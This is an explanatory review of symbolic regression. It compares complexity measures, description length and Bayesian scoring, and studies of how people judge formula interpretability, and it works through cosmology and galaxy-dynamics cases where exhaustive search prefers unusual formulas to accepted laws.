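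**Constants** need a longer description the more precisely they are stated. Stating a constant θ in steps of size Δ takes ln(|θ|/Δ) nats for the number of steps and ln 2 for the sign. In steps of 0.1, the constant 4.1 is 41 steps and takes ln 41 + ln 2 ≈ 4.41 nats. In steps of 0.001, it takes 9.01. Coarser steps shorten the description but worsen the fit, and the best compromise is Δ = √(12/I), where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the fit worsens when the constant moves. With p constants, the total is the sum of ½ ln I + ln |θ| over all of them, minus (p/2) ln 3.

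The term for the residuals, the differences between the data and the formula's predictions, is −ln L. Here L is the likelihood, which is the probability (strictly, the probability density) that the formula gives to the observed data when its constants take their best-fitting values.

The structure cost depends heavily on the operator set, the list of operations the user allows before the search begins. If the list includes the tangent, the program can write tan(x), which has two nodes and two distinct symbols, for a structure cost of 2 ln 2 = 1.39 nats. If it includes only sine, cosine and division, the program must write sin(x)/cos(x), which has five nodes and four distinct symbols, for a structure cost of 5 ln 4 = 6.93 nats. Both expressions are the same function and fit any data equally well, so the difference of 5.55 nats comes entirely from the operator set.

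Three small formulas show how much the measures differ. In La Cava's measure, every variable counts as 1 and every operation has a weight of 2, except in its last column, where sine has a weight of 3.

| Formula | Nodes | Levels | Kommenda and colleagues | La Cava, sine 2 | La Cava, sine 3 | k ln n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin(sin(sin(x))) | 4 | 4 | 65,536 | 8 | 27 | 2.77 |
| x × x + x | 5 | 3 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 5.49 |
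| (x × x) × (x × x) | 7 | 3 | 100 | 16 | 16 | 4.85 |

The triple sine is the simplest of the three by node count and by k ln n, but the most complex by depth and by the Kommenda measure. In La Cava's measure, it changes from the simplest to the most complex when the weight of a sine rises from 2 to 3. The fourth power has more nodes than x × x + x but a lower k ln n, because it repeats the same two symbols. If the program gains a "square" operation, the fourth power becomes the square of a square, with three nodes and a k ln n of 2.08 nats, which makes it the simplest of the three by both node count and k ln n.

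This scheme gives low complexity scores to expressions that repeat symbols, even where a scientist would find the repetition strange. Desmond gives the example of sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) and sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)). Both have five nodes and use the same four symbols, so both score 6.93 nats, although physicists who study oscillations see sums of sines all the time and hardly ever see nested sines. Measuring both structure and error in nats settles how to trade one against the other, but leaves open which structures should count as simple.

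### The Bayesian score

Probability theory leads to nearly the same formula from a different starting point. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, ask how probable each candidate equation is, given the data. By Bayes' theorem, that probability is proportional to the equation's prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the data, averaged over all the values its constants might take. An equation with many constants may fit the data well at one setting of those constants but badly at most others, which lowers the average.

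The average is usually too hard to calculate exactly. A standard approximation gives

score = ½ BIC − ln P,

where P is the prior and lower scores are better. BIC is the Bayesian information criterion, −2 ln L + (p + 1) ln N, for a formula with p constants and N measurements. (The extra 1 is for the unknown amount of noise, and is the same for every formula.) Written out, the score is

−ln L + ½(p + 1) ln N − ln P.

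The terms match those of description length almost one for one. The residual term −ln L appears in both. The structure term k ln n corresponds to −ln P, so using it is the same as giving each formula a prior of n⁻ᵏ. For the constants, the Fisher information I normally grows in proportion to the number of measurements N, so each ½ ln I in the description length contains a ½ ln N. In both scores, a constant therefore adds about 2.3 nats more with 100 measurements than with one, and 3.5 nats more with 1,000.

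Differences in the score also convert into odds. A formula that scores d nats better than another is eᵈ times as probable. The 5.55-nat difference between tan(x) and sin(x)/cos(x) therefore gives odds of 256 to 1 in favour of tan(x) before any data are considered, even though both expressions describe the same function.

Treating all formulas as equally plausible is still a prior, and Guimerà and Sales-Pardo explain why it is far from neutral. With four symbols there are 1,024 strings of length five and over a million of length ten, so equal plausibility for each string makes length ten about a thousand times more plausible than length five overall. A prior of n⁻ᵏ, where n is the number of symbols and k is the formula's length, cancels this effect exactly. As long as n stays fixed, every length gets the same total plausibility, and a short formula gets a larger share only because there are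 fewer formulas of its length. This preference for brevity is much weaker than a physicist's enthusiasm for short laws might suggest.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo use a different prior, which penalizes each operation according to how often it appears in a collection of published formulas. They concede that this choice is in a sense arbitrary, but defend it because it is explicit and anyone can inspect it. This prior, too, assigns the same probability to the sum of sines and the nested sines, because it counts operations and ignores their arrangement.

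They also offer stronger arguments for the Bayesian approach, including that anyone who bets on formulas by some other rule can be led into a set of bets that is certain to lose. These arguments support combining prior and fit in the Bayesian way, but they don't determine which prior to use. The authors' claim that no method does better on average assumes that the true formulas come from a known distribution and that the program uses it as its prior. The prior can decide the result when there is little data, but with enough data it stops mattering, provided it doesn't rule out the true formula, because the evidence from the fit keeps growing while the prior stays the same.

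Unlike PySR's score, the Bayesian score also depends on the number of measurements. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve of unknown width, −ln L equals (N/2) ln(mean squared error) plus a constant. Suppose that adding one constant to a formula lowers the mean squared error by 5%. With 10 measurements, this lowers −ln L by 0.26 nats, which is less than the 1.15-nat penalty for the constant alone. With 1,000 measurements, it lowers −ln L by 25.6 nats, far more than the penalty of 3.45. PySR's score is the same in both cases.

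### A straight line with noise

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo tested the two approaches on one of the easiest problems, finding the equation of a straight line. They generated 10, 100 or 1,000 points from y = −2.3 + 4.1x and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, 0.5, 5 or 50. For each of the twelve combinations, they ran their own program, the Bayesian machine scientist, and PySR with its default settings.

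With little noise, both PySR and the Bayesian program found the line. As the noise grew, PySR began to return complicated curves that fit the random scatter, even when it had many data points. The Bayesian program generally still returned the line. At the highest noise levels it sometimes returned an equation simpler than the true one, but the error was very small compared with the noise, so the true line would have predicted new measurements hardly any better.

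A second, even easier test used data consisting of a constant, 31, plus noise, so x had no effect. The Bayesian program identified a constant every time, while PySR always failed, even with little noise and 1,000 points.

The selection rule is part of the explanation. A constant is the simplest formula, so it comes first on the front and there is no earlier formula to measure its improvement against. Every later formula on the front has, by definition, a lower error than the one before it, and so has a positive score. The rule picks the formula with the steepest drop in error, without testing whether any of the drops is larger than chance would produce. A user who read through the front would have found the right answer, the constant, listed first.

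The other part, according to Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, is that minimizing squared error omits the ½ ln N penalty for each constant. In Bayesian terms, this is equivalent to using a prior that favours formulas with more constants. So a program that users value for its simple formulas can favour complicated ones under its default settings.

The test favours the Bayesian program. Its creators designed the test, the noise was exactly the kind they assumed in their score, and the true formulas were the simplest possible. An experienced PySR user would probably also have changed the defaults for such noisy data. Even so, the failure on the constant follows from the rule itself, and more data would not fix it.

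### Comparing the criteria

In a broader comparison, *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026) studied the ranking of formulas separately from the search for them. They generated 100 noisy data points from each of seven known formulas. Then they made rivals by replacing a random part of the true formula with a random expression and refitting the constants, and collected 100 rivals that fitted the noisy data better than the true formula did. A good criterion should still rank the true formula near the top.

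Besides description length and BIC, they tested three other methods. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds the same penalty for each constant regardless of how much data there is, and a corrected version of AIC is meant for small samples. The third, a bootstrap method, estimates how much a formula is fitting noise by refitting it to many artificial data sets. The table shows the true formula's place in each ranking.

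| Criterion | Average place | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 5.1 | 2 | 8 |
| BIC | 6.0 | 2 | 11 |
| Corrected AIC | 7.4 | 4 | 12 |
| AIC | 8.9 | 4 | 15 |
| Bootstrap | 31.7 | 7 | 74 |

Ranking by fit alone did far worse than any of these. The formulas ranked highest by description length also tended to be the shortest, and on six of the seven problems they had the lowest or nearly the lowest error on new data. Soltani and colleagues recommend description length as the default, with BIC as the next choice.

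The results by problem are less decisive. BIC ranked the true formula higher than description length did on four of the seven problems, and description length has the better average because BIC did badly on two of the others. No criterion ranked the true formula first on any of the seven. BIC's success on those four problems is a little surprising, since BIC on its own has no prior and doesn't penalize structure. It gives a formula with five nested sines and one constant the same penalty as a straight line through the origin. Penalizing structure clearly produced shorter formulas in this study, but seven problems are too few to show that it makes a program better at recognizing the true one.

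The conditions were also easier than those of real research. The tests used only one noise level, and every criterion that depends on that level was given its true value, except the bootstrap, which had to estimate it. Soltani and colleagues contrast their findings with a study by Ramlan and colleagues, also from 2026, that compared several of the same criteria and PySR's score on 20 real data sets. No criterion was reliable across all of those data sets. Criteria that stressed accuracy often selected formulas that were too elaborate, while those that stressed simplicity selected formulas that were too crude. Soltani and colleagues suggest that the real data may have violated the criteria's assumptions about noise, or that the results differed because the two studies generated their candidate formulas differently.

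## Do people understand the formulas that programs call simple?

A computer can calculate a formula's node count or description length without anyone reading the formula. But researchers have long assumed that people can understand short formulas. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) finds an early example in work on recovering conserved quantities, such as energy, from data. The researchers who did that work described their concise expressions as "amenable to human interpretation", and later researchers built on the idea without clearly defining interpretability.

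A few groups have tested people's reactions to formulas. They measured four things: whether people answered questions about a formula correctly, which of two formulas they chose, how much they trusted a formula, and how similar they thought a formula was to a known law.

### A quiz about random formulas

For *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues wrote an online quiz that tested two abilities. The first, simulatability, is the ability to work out a formula's output from its inputs. In a sample question, participants had to choose whether (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14), with x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28, was closest to −410, −41, 410 or −20.5. The numerator is 41 and the denominator is cos(3.14), or about −1, so the answer is −41.

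The second, decomposability, is being able to understand a formula part by part. The quiz tested this by asking how a formula behaves as one variable changes. One question was about 5√sin(x − 3.14) for x between −1 and 1. When x is positive the sine is negative and has no real square root, so the right answer was that the function is bounded but not always defined.

A program generated 1,000 formulas at random from four variables, some constants, the four arithmetic operations, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. Virgolin and colleagues emailed the quiz to students and staff at their own institutions and posted it on Reddit and Twitter. In about 35 days, 334 people each answered eight questions, for a total of 2,672 answers. They also rated their confidence in each answer on a four-point scale.

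Virgolin and colleagues then grouped formulas with similar structures. For each group, they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence. If 80% of the answers were right and confidence averaged two-thirds of the maximum, for example, the group scored 53%. After dropping groups with fewer than ten answers they had 73 left, and fitted this formula to them:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × length − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operations.

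Length is the number of nodes. Non-arithmetic operations are functions such as sines and square roots, and the last term counts how often one is applied directly to another. Adding "+ x" to a formula adds two nodes and one operation, which lowers the score by 0.9. Putting a sine around an existing sine lowers it by 8.6, which is more than adding "+ x" nine times would.

### When the longer formula scores better

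In *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science*, De Franca, Virgolin and colleagues (2023) give an example of a longer formula that can be easier to reason about than a shorter one. If f, g and h are non-arithmetic functions, f(g(h(x))) has four nodes and f(x) + h(x) × g(x) has eight. The quiz-based score also rates the longer formula as easier, at about 65 compared with 58 for the shorter. The table also applies the score to two pairs of formulas from earlier sections.

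| Formula | Nodes | Operations | Non-arithmetic | Nested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(g(h(x))) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 57.6 |
| f(x) + h(x) × g(x) | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 64.8 |
| sin(sin(sin(0.07r) + 0.48)) | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 60.3 |
| Gm₁m₂/r² | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 75.3 |
| sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 65.3 |
| sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 69.8 |

In the first pair, the longer formula loses 1.8 points for its extra nodes and operations but avoids a 9-point penalty for nesting. Newton's law, although it has one more node, scores much higher than the nested sines that PySR proposed for gravity. The last two formulas also get different scores, although they have the same node count and the same value on Desmond's structure cost.

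These scores are predictions from a roughly fitted formula, as nobody asked the respondents to compare the pairs. Virgolin and colleagues tested the formula by repeatedly fitting it to all but one group and predicting the result for the group left out. The predictions accounted for just over half of the variation (a test R² of 0.545), and their average error was 26%. A gap of seven points is therefore weak evidence about any particular pair.

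The small penalty for length is also easy to misread. If every arithmetic operation joins two branches and every other operation has one, then

length = 2 × operations − non-arithmetic operations + 1.

Once the operations are known, length adds no information, except for powers, which also have two branches. The data therefore can't show how much of the penalty comes from length and how much from operations. Substituting for length gives an equivalent score of 78.9 − 0.9 × operations − 3.2 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings. The quiz results do support the conclusion that an extra arithmetic operation, together with the variable or constant it adds, makes a formula only slightly harder, while nesting makes it much harder.

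Even that can't hold for formulas of every size. A formula with 23 arithmetic operations and 47 nodes would score 58.2, slightly better than f(g(h(x))), though few people could keep track of so many operations. The quiz formulas had at most 31 nodes, so the respondents never saw one that long.

The score also mixes tested understanding with the feeling of understanding, because it multiplies by confidence. The two were almost unrelated in Kinnear and Inglis's study of students. Virgolin and colleagues used random formulas whose variables stood for nothing, so a physicist could not use knowledge of forces or energies to make sense of them. They also had too few respondents, with too uneven a spread of expertise, to analyse experts separately.

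They then used the score in place of node count in a genetic programming system, and ran both versions 50 times on each of 13 problems. Among the more accurate formulas, those found with the score had significantly lower errors on new data for nine problems. These formulas were often longer, but typically contained fewer non-arithmetic operations. On a problem about heating energy, for instance, the typical formula found with the score had 13 nodes and an error of 0.085, compared with 8 nodes and 0.132 when the program minimized node count.

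Virgolin and colleagues suggest that the search did better because the score draws on several features, which keeps the population of formulas more varied. They call the resulting formulas "arguably more interpretable" but didn't ask anyone to judge them. These runs also allowed formulas of up to 100 nodes and included exponentials and logarithms, which the quiz had not covered.

### Learning one person's taste

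Using a single score for everyone assumes that people find the same formulas clear. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) tried to learn each user's taste during the search. While a genetic programming system evolved formulas, it showed the user two at a time, and the user clicked the one they found more interpretable. A neural network learned from these clicks to estimate how interpretable the user would find other formulas, and the search used these estimates instead of a fixed measure. To save effort, the system asked about the formulas on which the network was least certain.

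Sixty-one engineering students in Italy and Sweden tried the system in sessions of about ten minutes, completing 49 runs on Boston house prices and 45 on German credit decisions. By the end, the users' networks ranked formulas fairly similarly. Across about 9,000 formulas, a formula's position in two users' rankings differed by about 390 places on average, compared with about 3,000 for random rankings. Users' rankings differed by an average of about 600 places from one based on the 2020 score, and about 750 from one based on node count. Some pairs of users disagreed much more than the average pair.

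These figures probably overstate how much the students agreed. Every network was first trained on the 2020 score, so the networks were already similar before any student made a choice. A screenshot of the system also shows a node count beneath each formula, which may have encouraged students to choose the shorter one.

At the end of each run, the students compared its personalized formulas with similarly accurate ones from searches that had used node count or the 2020 score, without being told which were which. Among the simpler formulas, the method made little difference to their preferences. Among the more complex ones for house prices, they favoured the personalized formulas by about 20% over those from node count and almost 15% over those from the 2020 score. For credit decisions, they favoured the personalized formulas by 10% over those from the 2020 score, but favoured the node-count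 formulas by about 7% over the personalized ones.

Virgolin and colleagues explain the exception by noting that simple sums worked well on the credit data. The formulas had no sines or logarithms to nest, so they differed little except in size. This explanation fits the quiz results and suggests that node count is a reasonable guide to clarity when formulas can use only arithmetic operators.

They call the overall preference for the personalized formulas "only marginal". One reason they give is that the students were not experts in housing or credit and did not know what the variables meant. The students could judge how a formula looked, but not whether it made sense as an account of house prices.

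In a later test of a revised version of the system, users tended to prefer formulas made without their input. For *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*, Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues (2024) recruited 42 computer science and engineering students at the University of Trieste, who used the system on the Boston data and on a heating problem. After each run, the students compared four pairs of formulas, each containing one formula from their own run and one of similar accuracy made without their input. The order was random, the labels were hidden, and students could rate the two as equally good or bad. Three of the five researchers had worked on the 2021 system, so they had no obvious reason to want an unfavourable result.

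Nadizar and colleagues suggest that the network had too little feedback to learn from. The students barely reached 50 rounds of feedback per run, compared with about 100 in 2021, and the network often failed to predict their choices. In earlier tests with simulated users, it typically could not rank formulas well after fewer than 50 rounds. The students who gave a lot of feedback did prefer their own formulas, which fits this explanation. But those students chose to give more feedback and may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as having clearer preferences.

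The revised system also gave the network a different description of each formula. The 2021 version used six features, including length and the longest chain of nested functions. The new version was meant to work on models other than formulas too, so it counted each operation and each variable separately, which came to 24 numbers for the Boston data. Nadizar and colleagues suggest that this description was too large for the network to learn from so few clicks. It also didn't record which functions were nested inside which, and had only a few numbers for the tree's overall shape. Nesting had the largest penalty in the 2020 score, so the network may have lacked the most important information.

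The test is not evidence against using human judgement in general, because in half the pairs the rival formula came from a search guided by the 2020 score, which was based on the answers of hundreds of people. If a user is willing to give only ten minutes of feedback, other people's answers may be a better guide than a network trained on the user's own clicks.

### One expert's trust in pandemic forecasts

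Scientists usually know what their variables mean, so they may reject a clear formula that contradicts what they know. The 2022 symbolic regression competition that de Franca and colleagues describe included a test closer to this situation. Programs searched for formulas to forecast COVID-19 cases, hospitalizations and deaths in New York state, using data from August 2020 to April 2022. The inputs included recent counts, mask mandates and school closures. M. S. Majumder, an infectious-disease expert and co-author, rated agreement with the statement "I trust this model" from 1 to 5.

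*SRBench++* (De Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account. It describes forecasts two weeks ahead, while the 2023 paper describes forecasts one day ahead, but the two papers report identical scores. The title refers to SRBench, the field's standard benchmark, which uses formula size as its only measure of interpretability on real data. For each problem, Majumder rated each program's most accurate formula from ten runs. The screen showed the formula, graphs of its predictions, its R², its simplicity score and the name of the program.

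The rating was therefore not an independent check on the machine measures, because Majumder could see them. The organizers then combined trust with accuracy and simplicity, using a harmonic mean, which penalizes a low value on any one of the three. Simplicity was based on node count. The eight finalists scored as follows:

| Program | Final score |
|---|---|
| uDSR | 5.75 |
| QLattice | 5.21 |
| GeneticEngine | 4.99 |
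| Operon | 4.80 |
| Bingo | 4.66 |
| PySR | 4.17 |
| PS-Tree | 3.15 |
| E2ET | 2.72 |

Readers cannot recover the trust ratings from this table. The scores appear to be harmonic means of ranks, as they were elsewhere in the competition, with 8 for the best of the eight programs. A program ranked 8 for trust, 8 for accuracy and 2 for simplicity would score 3/(1/8 + 1/8 + 1/2) = 4, the same as a program ranked 4 on all three. The program that the expert trusted most could therefore tie with one that the expert trusted much less.

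PySR shows why this matters. It was among the top three for simplicity on the competition's artificial problems, yet came sixth here. That could mean that Majumder distrusted its short formulas, but it could also mean that they were less accurate, or that PySR produced longer formulas on this data. The organizers describe the winning formula for deaths, from uDSR, as a plausible and fairly simple linear model with one interaction between variables. (uDSR combines neural networks, genetic programming and other methods.)

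Expert ratings are also hard to collect consistently. De Franca and colleagues note that experts must first decide what "interpretable" means to them, and that rating formulas one after another can distort the results. Comparing every pair of formulas would help, but eight programs already give 28 pairs for each forecast, or 84 for all three. When a new program appears, other researchers also can't rerun an expert's ratings as they can a node count.

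Recent benchmark work has mostly addressed other problems. Cava Lab's *Symbolic Regression GECCO Competition* (2023) describes the next contest, where ten teams competed for the best trade-off between accuracy and simplicity and four entered a track for analysis before and after the search. Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, updated SRBench and asked the field to standardize how researchers tune programs, limit running time and allocate computing power. *ERBench* (2026), in its review of earlier benchmarks, credits *SRBench++* with introducing expert ratings of interpretability.

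### Similarity to a known law

When researchers test a program on a law they already know, they can compare its formula with that law. In *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*, Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2024) studied how to measure how close the two are. They built data sets from 120 physics formulas, mostly from Richard Feynman's lectures, and tested eight programs on them.

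The usual measure, R², depends only on a formula's predictions. Matsubara and colleagues proposed comparing the expression trees as well. Their edit distance is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions or renamings needed to turn the program's tree into the true one, divided by the number of nodes in the true tree and capped at 1. For example, the friction law F = μN has a tree of three nodes (a multiplication sign, μ and N). Turning μ + N into μN takes one change, so the distance is 1/3. The measure treats all constants as the same symbol, so the distance between 2x and 5x is zero.

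Accuracy and edit distance from the true law can rank programs in opposite orders. On the 30 easiest problems, uDSR's formulas all had an R² above 0.999, while only 20 of PySR's did. But PySR's formulas were closer to the true laws, with an average edit distance of 0.27 compared with 0.48 for uDSR, and PySR recovered the true law slightly more often.

Matsubara and colleagues tested whether edit distance or R² agrees better with people's judgements. They recruited 23 volunteers who had doctorates or were studying for them, in fields from physics to nutrition. The volunteers compared programs' formulas with the true ones on 24 problems and rated each formula from 1 ("completely different") to 5 ("equivalent"). The correlation between ratings and edit distance was −0.416, so people tended to give lower ratings to formulas that were further from the true ones. The correlation between ratings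 and R² was 0.005, which is practically zero.

An accurate formula can look wrong for reasons that barely affect its R². Matsubara and colleagues added irrelevant variables to the data they gave a program called DSR, and about 45% of its formulas with an R² above 0.999 contained at least one of those variables. A physicist would immediately notice a meaningless variable in a law, even if it hardly changed the predictions.

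However, the comparison favoured edit distance, because the volunteers were asked about similarity to the true formula, which is almost exactly what edit distance measures. The researchers also chose the formulas by taking the best one on each measure, so many may have had similar R² values, which would weaken any correlation with R². Even edit distance accounts for only about 17% of the variation in ratings. It also can't help a scientist find an unknown law, because calculating it requires the true formula.

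### Why none of this measures elegance

A person's answers to the four kinds of question can differ. An epidemiologist could easily calculate the output of a formula in which deaths fall as infections rise, but still not trust it. A physicist could recognize that a formula nearly matches a known law but be unable to say how it behaves. The students in the preference studies could call a formula clear without knowing whether it was about house prices or credit.

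None of these studies asked people whether a formula was elegant. Inglis and Aberdein's survey gives some reason to expect that asking would have produced different results, since mathematicians' ratings of proofs as "elegant" and as "simple" were almost unrelated. Ratings of "enlightening" were much closer to those of "beautiful", but being enlightened by a proof takes more than being able to calculate with it. The 2020 score gives the friction law F = μN 78.0 points and E = mc² 77.1, but probably few physicists would call the friction law more elegant.

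## What happens when the program's best equation is not the one scientists use?

When a program returns an equation that scientists don't use, it may have scored equations by different criteria than scientists use, or its search may have missed the scientists' equation. With genetic programming, we can't tell which explanation is right, because it tests only some of the possible formulas and nobody knows how likely it is to miss a good one. Exhaustive symbolic regression removes most of this doubt by testing every formula up to a chosen size.

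### Testing every formula

In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022) start with the possible shapes of an expression tree. Each node has zero, one or two branches, so a list of 0s, 1s and 2s describes a shape. There are 81 such lists of length four, but only four make a valid tree. Their program fills each valid shape with every suitable combination of variables, constants and operations.

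One variable, constants, reciprocals, powers and the four arithmetic operations can be combined into 5.2 million formulas of up to ten nodes. Many are duplicates. For example, θ₀ + θ₁ + x, where θ₀ and θ₁ are constants that the program fits, describes the same functions as θ₀ + x. The program removes the duplicates it can detect, which leaves 134,234 formulas. It then fits the constants in each one, starting from many random values, and ranks the results by description length (the number of nats needed to state the formula, its constants and its errors).

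So if an accepted law is within the size limit but doesn't rank first, the reason is how the program scores equations, not how it searches for them, provided it found the best constants. But the size limit is low. Desmond reports that a search up to ten nodes takes about 200 hours of processor time, and that even far more computing power would raise the limit by little more than one node.

### 0.6065 to the power x²

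Bartlett and colleagues tried the method on a standard benchmark of 100,000 points with no noise, where they could compare formulas by error alone. The error fell sharply at seven nodes, with the formula

y = 0.39894231 × 0.60653063^(x²).

Someone who knows statistics may recognise the first number as 1/√(2π) and the second as 1/√e. Substituting them gives y = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π), the standard normal distribution, or bell curve. With these exact values, the error was zero to within the computer's precision. PySR and three other programs missed the formula. In Desmond's later comparison, the program Operon found it, but with unnecessary constants that brought the expression to eleven nodes.

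If squaring counts as one operation, the machine's form has six nodes and the textbook form has eleven. But the textbook form makes it easier to see where the constants come from. The factor 1/√(2π) makes the area under the curve equal one, as the total probability must. The textbook form also extends easily to any standard deviation σ, as e^(−x²/2σ²)/(σ√(2π)). If σ doubles from 1 to 2, the machine's constants become 0.1995 and 0.8825, and few readers would notice that both depend on a single number.

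Part of this advantage is a kind of simplicity that node count doesn't measure. In the machine's equation, the two constants take about 37 nats to state to eight decimal places, and the structure takes about 10. If the program could use 2 and π as symbols, the textbook form would have no constants to fit and would take about 24 nats, so it would be simpler by description length despite its extra nodes. Desmond plans a version of the program that can replace fitted constants with whole numbers, e or π where this shortens the description.

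### The expansion of the universe

As the universe expands, it stretches the light travelling through it. Astronomers call the fractional stretch the redshift, z, and a higher redshift means that the light left its source longer ago. In the standard cosmological model, the Friedmann equation gives the expansion rate H at each redshift:

H² = H₀²(Ω_Λ + Ω_m(1 + z)³).

H₀ is today's expansion rate, and Ω_Λ and Ω_m are today's shares of dark energy and matter. The cube appears because matter thins out as space grows in three dimensions, while the density of dark energy stays the same. If we write x for 1 + z, the equation has the form θ₀ + θ₁x³.

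Bartlett and colleagues searched for a formula for H² in each of two data sets. One had 32 expansion rates that astronomers worked out from the ages of galaxies, and the other had 1,590 supernovae. The table splits each description length into its parts, in nats.

| Data | Formula | Errors | Structure | Constants | Total | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy ages | θ₀x² | 8.36 | 5.49 | 2.53 | 16.39 | 1 |
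| Galaxy ages | Friedmann | 7.28 | 12.48 | 3.76 | 23.51 | 39 |
| Supernovae | θ₀xˣ | 706.18 | 6.93 | 5.11 | 718.22 | 1 |
| Supernovae | Friedmann | 701.85 | 12.48 | 8.81 | 723.13 | 37 |

The gaps of 7.12 and 4.91 nats correspond to odds of about 1,240 to 1 and 136 to 1 against the Friedmann equation. It fits both data sets better than the top-ranked equation does, and ranks lower only because it takes longer to state. Some of that length comes from the program writing the cube as x × x × x. Writing it as a power would move the equation up to 38th and 34th.

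The winning equation for the supernova data, xˣ, does well partly by coincidence. For small z, xˣ is approximately 1 + z + z² + z³/2. If matter makes up exactly a third of the universe's contents, the Friedmann equation gives 1 + z + z² + z³/3, and the measured share is close to a third. The two formulas therefore nearly agree at low redshifts, where most of the data are. At a redshift of 10, however, the Friedmann equation gives an expansion rate about 20 times today's, while xˣ gives one more than 500,000 times today's. Under xˣ, the universe would have been less than 1,500 years old at that redshift, but astronomers have observed galaxies at higher redshifts.

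Cosmologists also have good reasons to prefer the Friedmann equation that don't depend on its behaviour at high redshift. It follows from general relativity, which has passed many other tests. Its constants are also physical quantities that independent measurements can check. The fits in the table imply a matter share of 0.32 from the galaxy ages and 0.33 from the supernovae, and the afterglow of the Big Bang gives 0.315. The constants in the winning formulas can't be checked this way, and the two formulas differ even though both describe the same universe. The program scored each data set separately, so none of this evidence could affect the ranking. The cosmologists' preference here rests on that evidence and has little to do with taste.

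Better data would also remove the disagreement. Bartlett and colleagues generated artificial measurements from the Friedmann equation and ran the search on them. The equation needed around 1,000 measurements to rank first when the errors were about 20%, as in the real galaxy ages, but only ten when the errors were 5% or less.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo describe this as a general limit. As noise increases, the true formula eventually ranks below a trivial one that the prior favours. They argue that beyond that point, no method can identify the true formula from the data alone.

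### Gravity in galaxies

Stars in the outer parts of galaxies orbit faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. Most astronomers attribute this to dark matter. A rival theory, Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND), instead changes the laws of motion or gravity at very low accelerations. If g is the acceleration that visible matter should cause, the observed acceleration should equal g when g is large and approach √(g × g₀) when g is small. Here g₀ is a new constant of nature, about 10⁻¹⁰ m/s².

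MOND does not specify the formula between these limits. Two common choices for the observed acceleration are the "Simple" function, g/2 + √(g²/4 + g × g₀), and the "RAR" (radial acceleration relation) function, g/(1 − e^(−√(g/g₀))).

Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023), in *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, tested about 22 million formulas of up to nine nodes on 2,696 measurements from 147 galaxies. With g in units of 10⁻¹⁰ m/s², the winner was

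0.84 × (|g − 0.02|^0.38 + g).

The Simple function was 55.8 nats behind it and the RAR function 57.9. Neither has an exact rank because the search did not generate them. The Simple function has ten nodes, and the RAR function contains a fixed 1, which was not among the allowed symbols. A more flexible version of the RAR function came 17th, 24.5 nats behind.

This gap comes from a better fit to the data. The winner has two more constants than the RAR function, but describing its errors takes 66 fewer nats. It is still an odd candidate for a law. Its graph has a sharp kink at g = 0.02 that doesn't match any feature of the data. Desmond and colleagues attribute the kink to the size limit. At high accelerations, the equation gives only 84% of the acceleration that Newton's laws predict from the visible matter alone. As g approaches zero, the predicted acceleration levels off at about 0.19, so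 a star far from any visible matter would still accelerate.

Desmond and colleagues also ran the search on artificial data generated from known formulas. When they generated the data with the RAR function, 15 other formulas scored better, the best by 6.3 nats. They then used the Simple function with an extra effect that some versions of MOND predict, in which the gravity of neighbouring galaxies alters the motions inside a galaxy. This formula has 59 nodes when written in full. It fitted the data it had generated almost as well as the winning formula did, but its description length was 130 nats longer. So a formula with a much longer description length than the winner's may still be true. They conclude that the real measurements are too noisy, and cover too narrow a range, to confirm MOND or rule it out.

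MOND's supporters can also point out that the theory predicted the relation when it was first proposed, as *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2024) notes. A successful prediction is stronger evidence than a formula chosen to fit the same data afterwards, but description length does not take this difference into account. However, the prediction supports only the two limits, not any particular formula between them. Choosing the Simple function over another with the same limits is closer to taste or habit. The limits can still be tested. Measurements of how galaxies bend light seem to support the square root at low accelerations, while some small galaxies seem to show the levelling off that many of the machine's formulas have.

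### The first moments of the universe

Many cosmologists think the universe expanded enormously within a tiny fraction of its first second, which they call inflation. In the simplest theories, a field φ, the inflaton, drove the expansion as its energy V(φ) slowly fell. Nobody knows the formula for V, which physicists call the potential. Theorists have proposed dozens of formulas, but the data amount to three numbers: the strength of the early ripples in density, how that strength varies with scale, and an upper limit on gravitational waves.

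Sousa, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal inflationary potentials*, ran the search with two operator sets. In both, the winner was

V = exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))).

The program's best equation has six nodes and no constants to fit. Desmond gives the ranks of three well-known potentials for one operator set. Starobinsky's, θ₀(1 − e^(−√(2/3)φ))², came 1,272nd, θ₀φ² came 8,697th and θ₀φ⁴ came 10,839th.

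The last two rank low mainly because they fit badly, so physicists and the program have the same reason to reject them. Under the study's assumptions, θ₀φ² predicts gravitational waves about 0.13 times as strong as the density ripples, well above the limit of 0.028. Starobinsky's potential fits well and ranks below the program's best equation mainly because it is longer.

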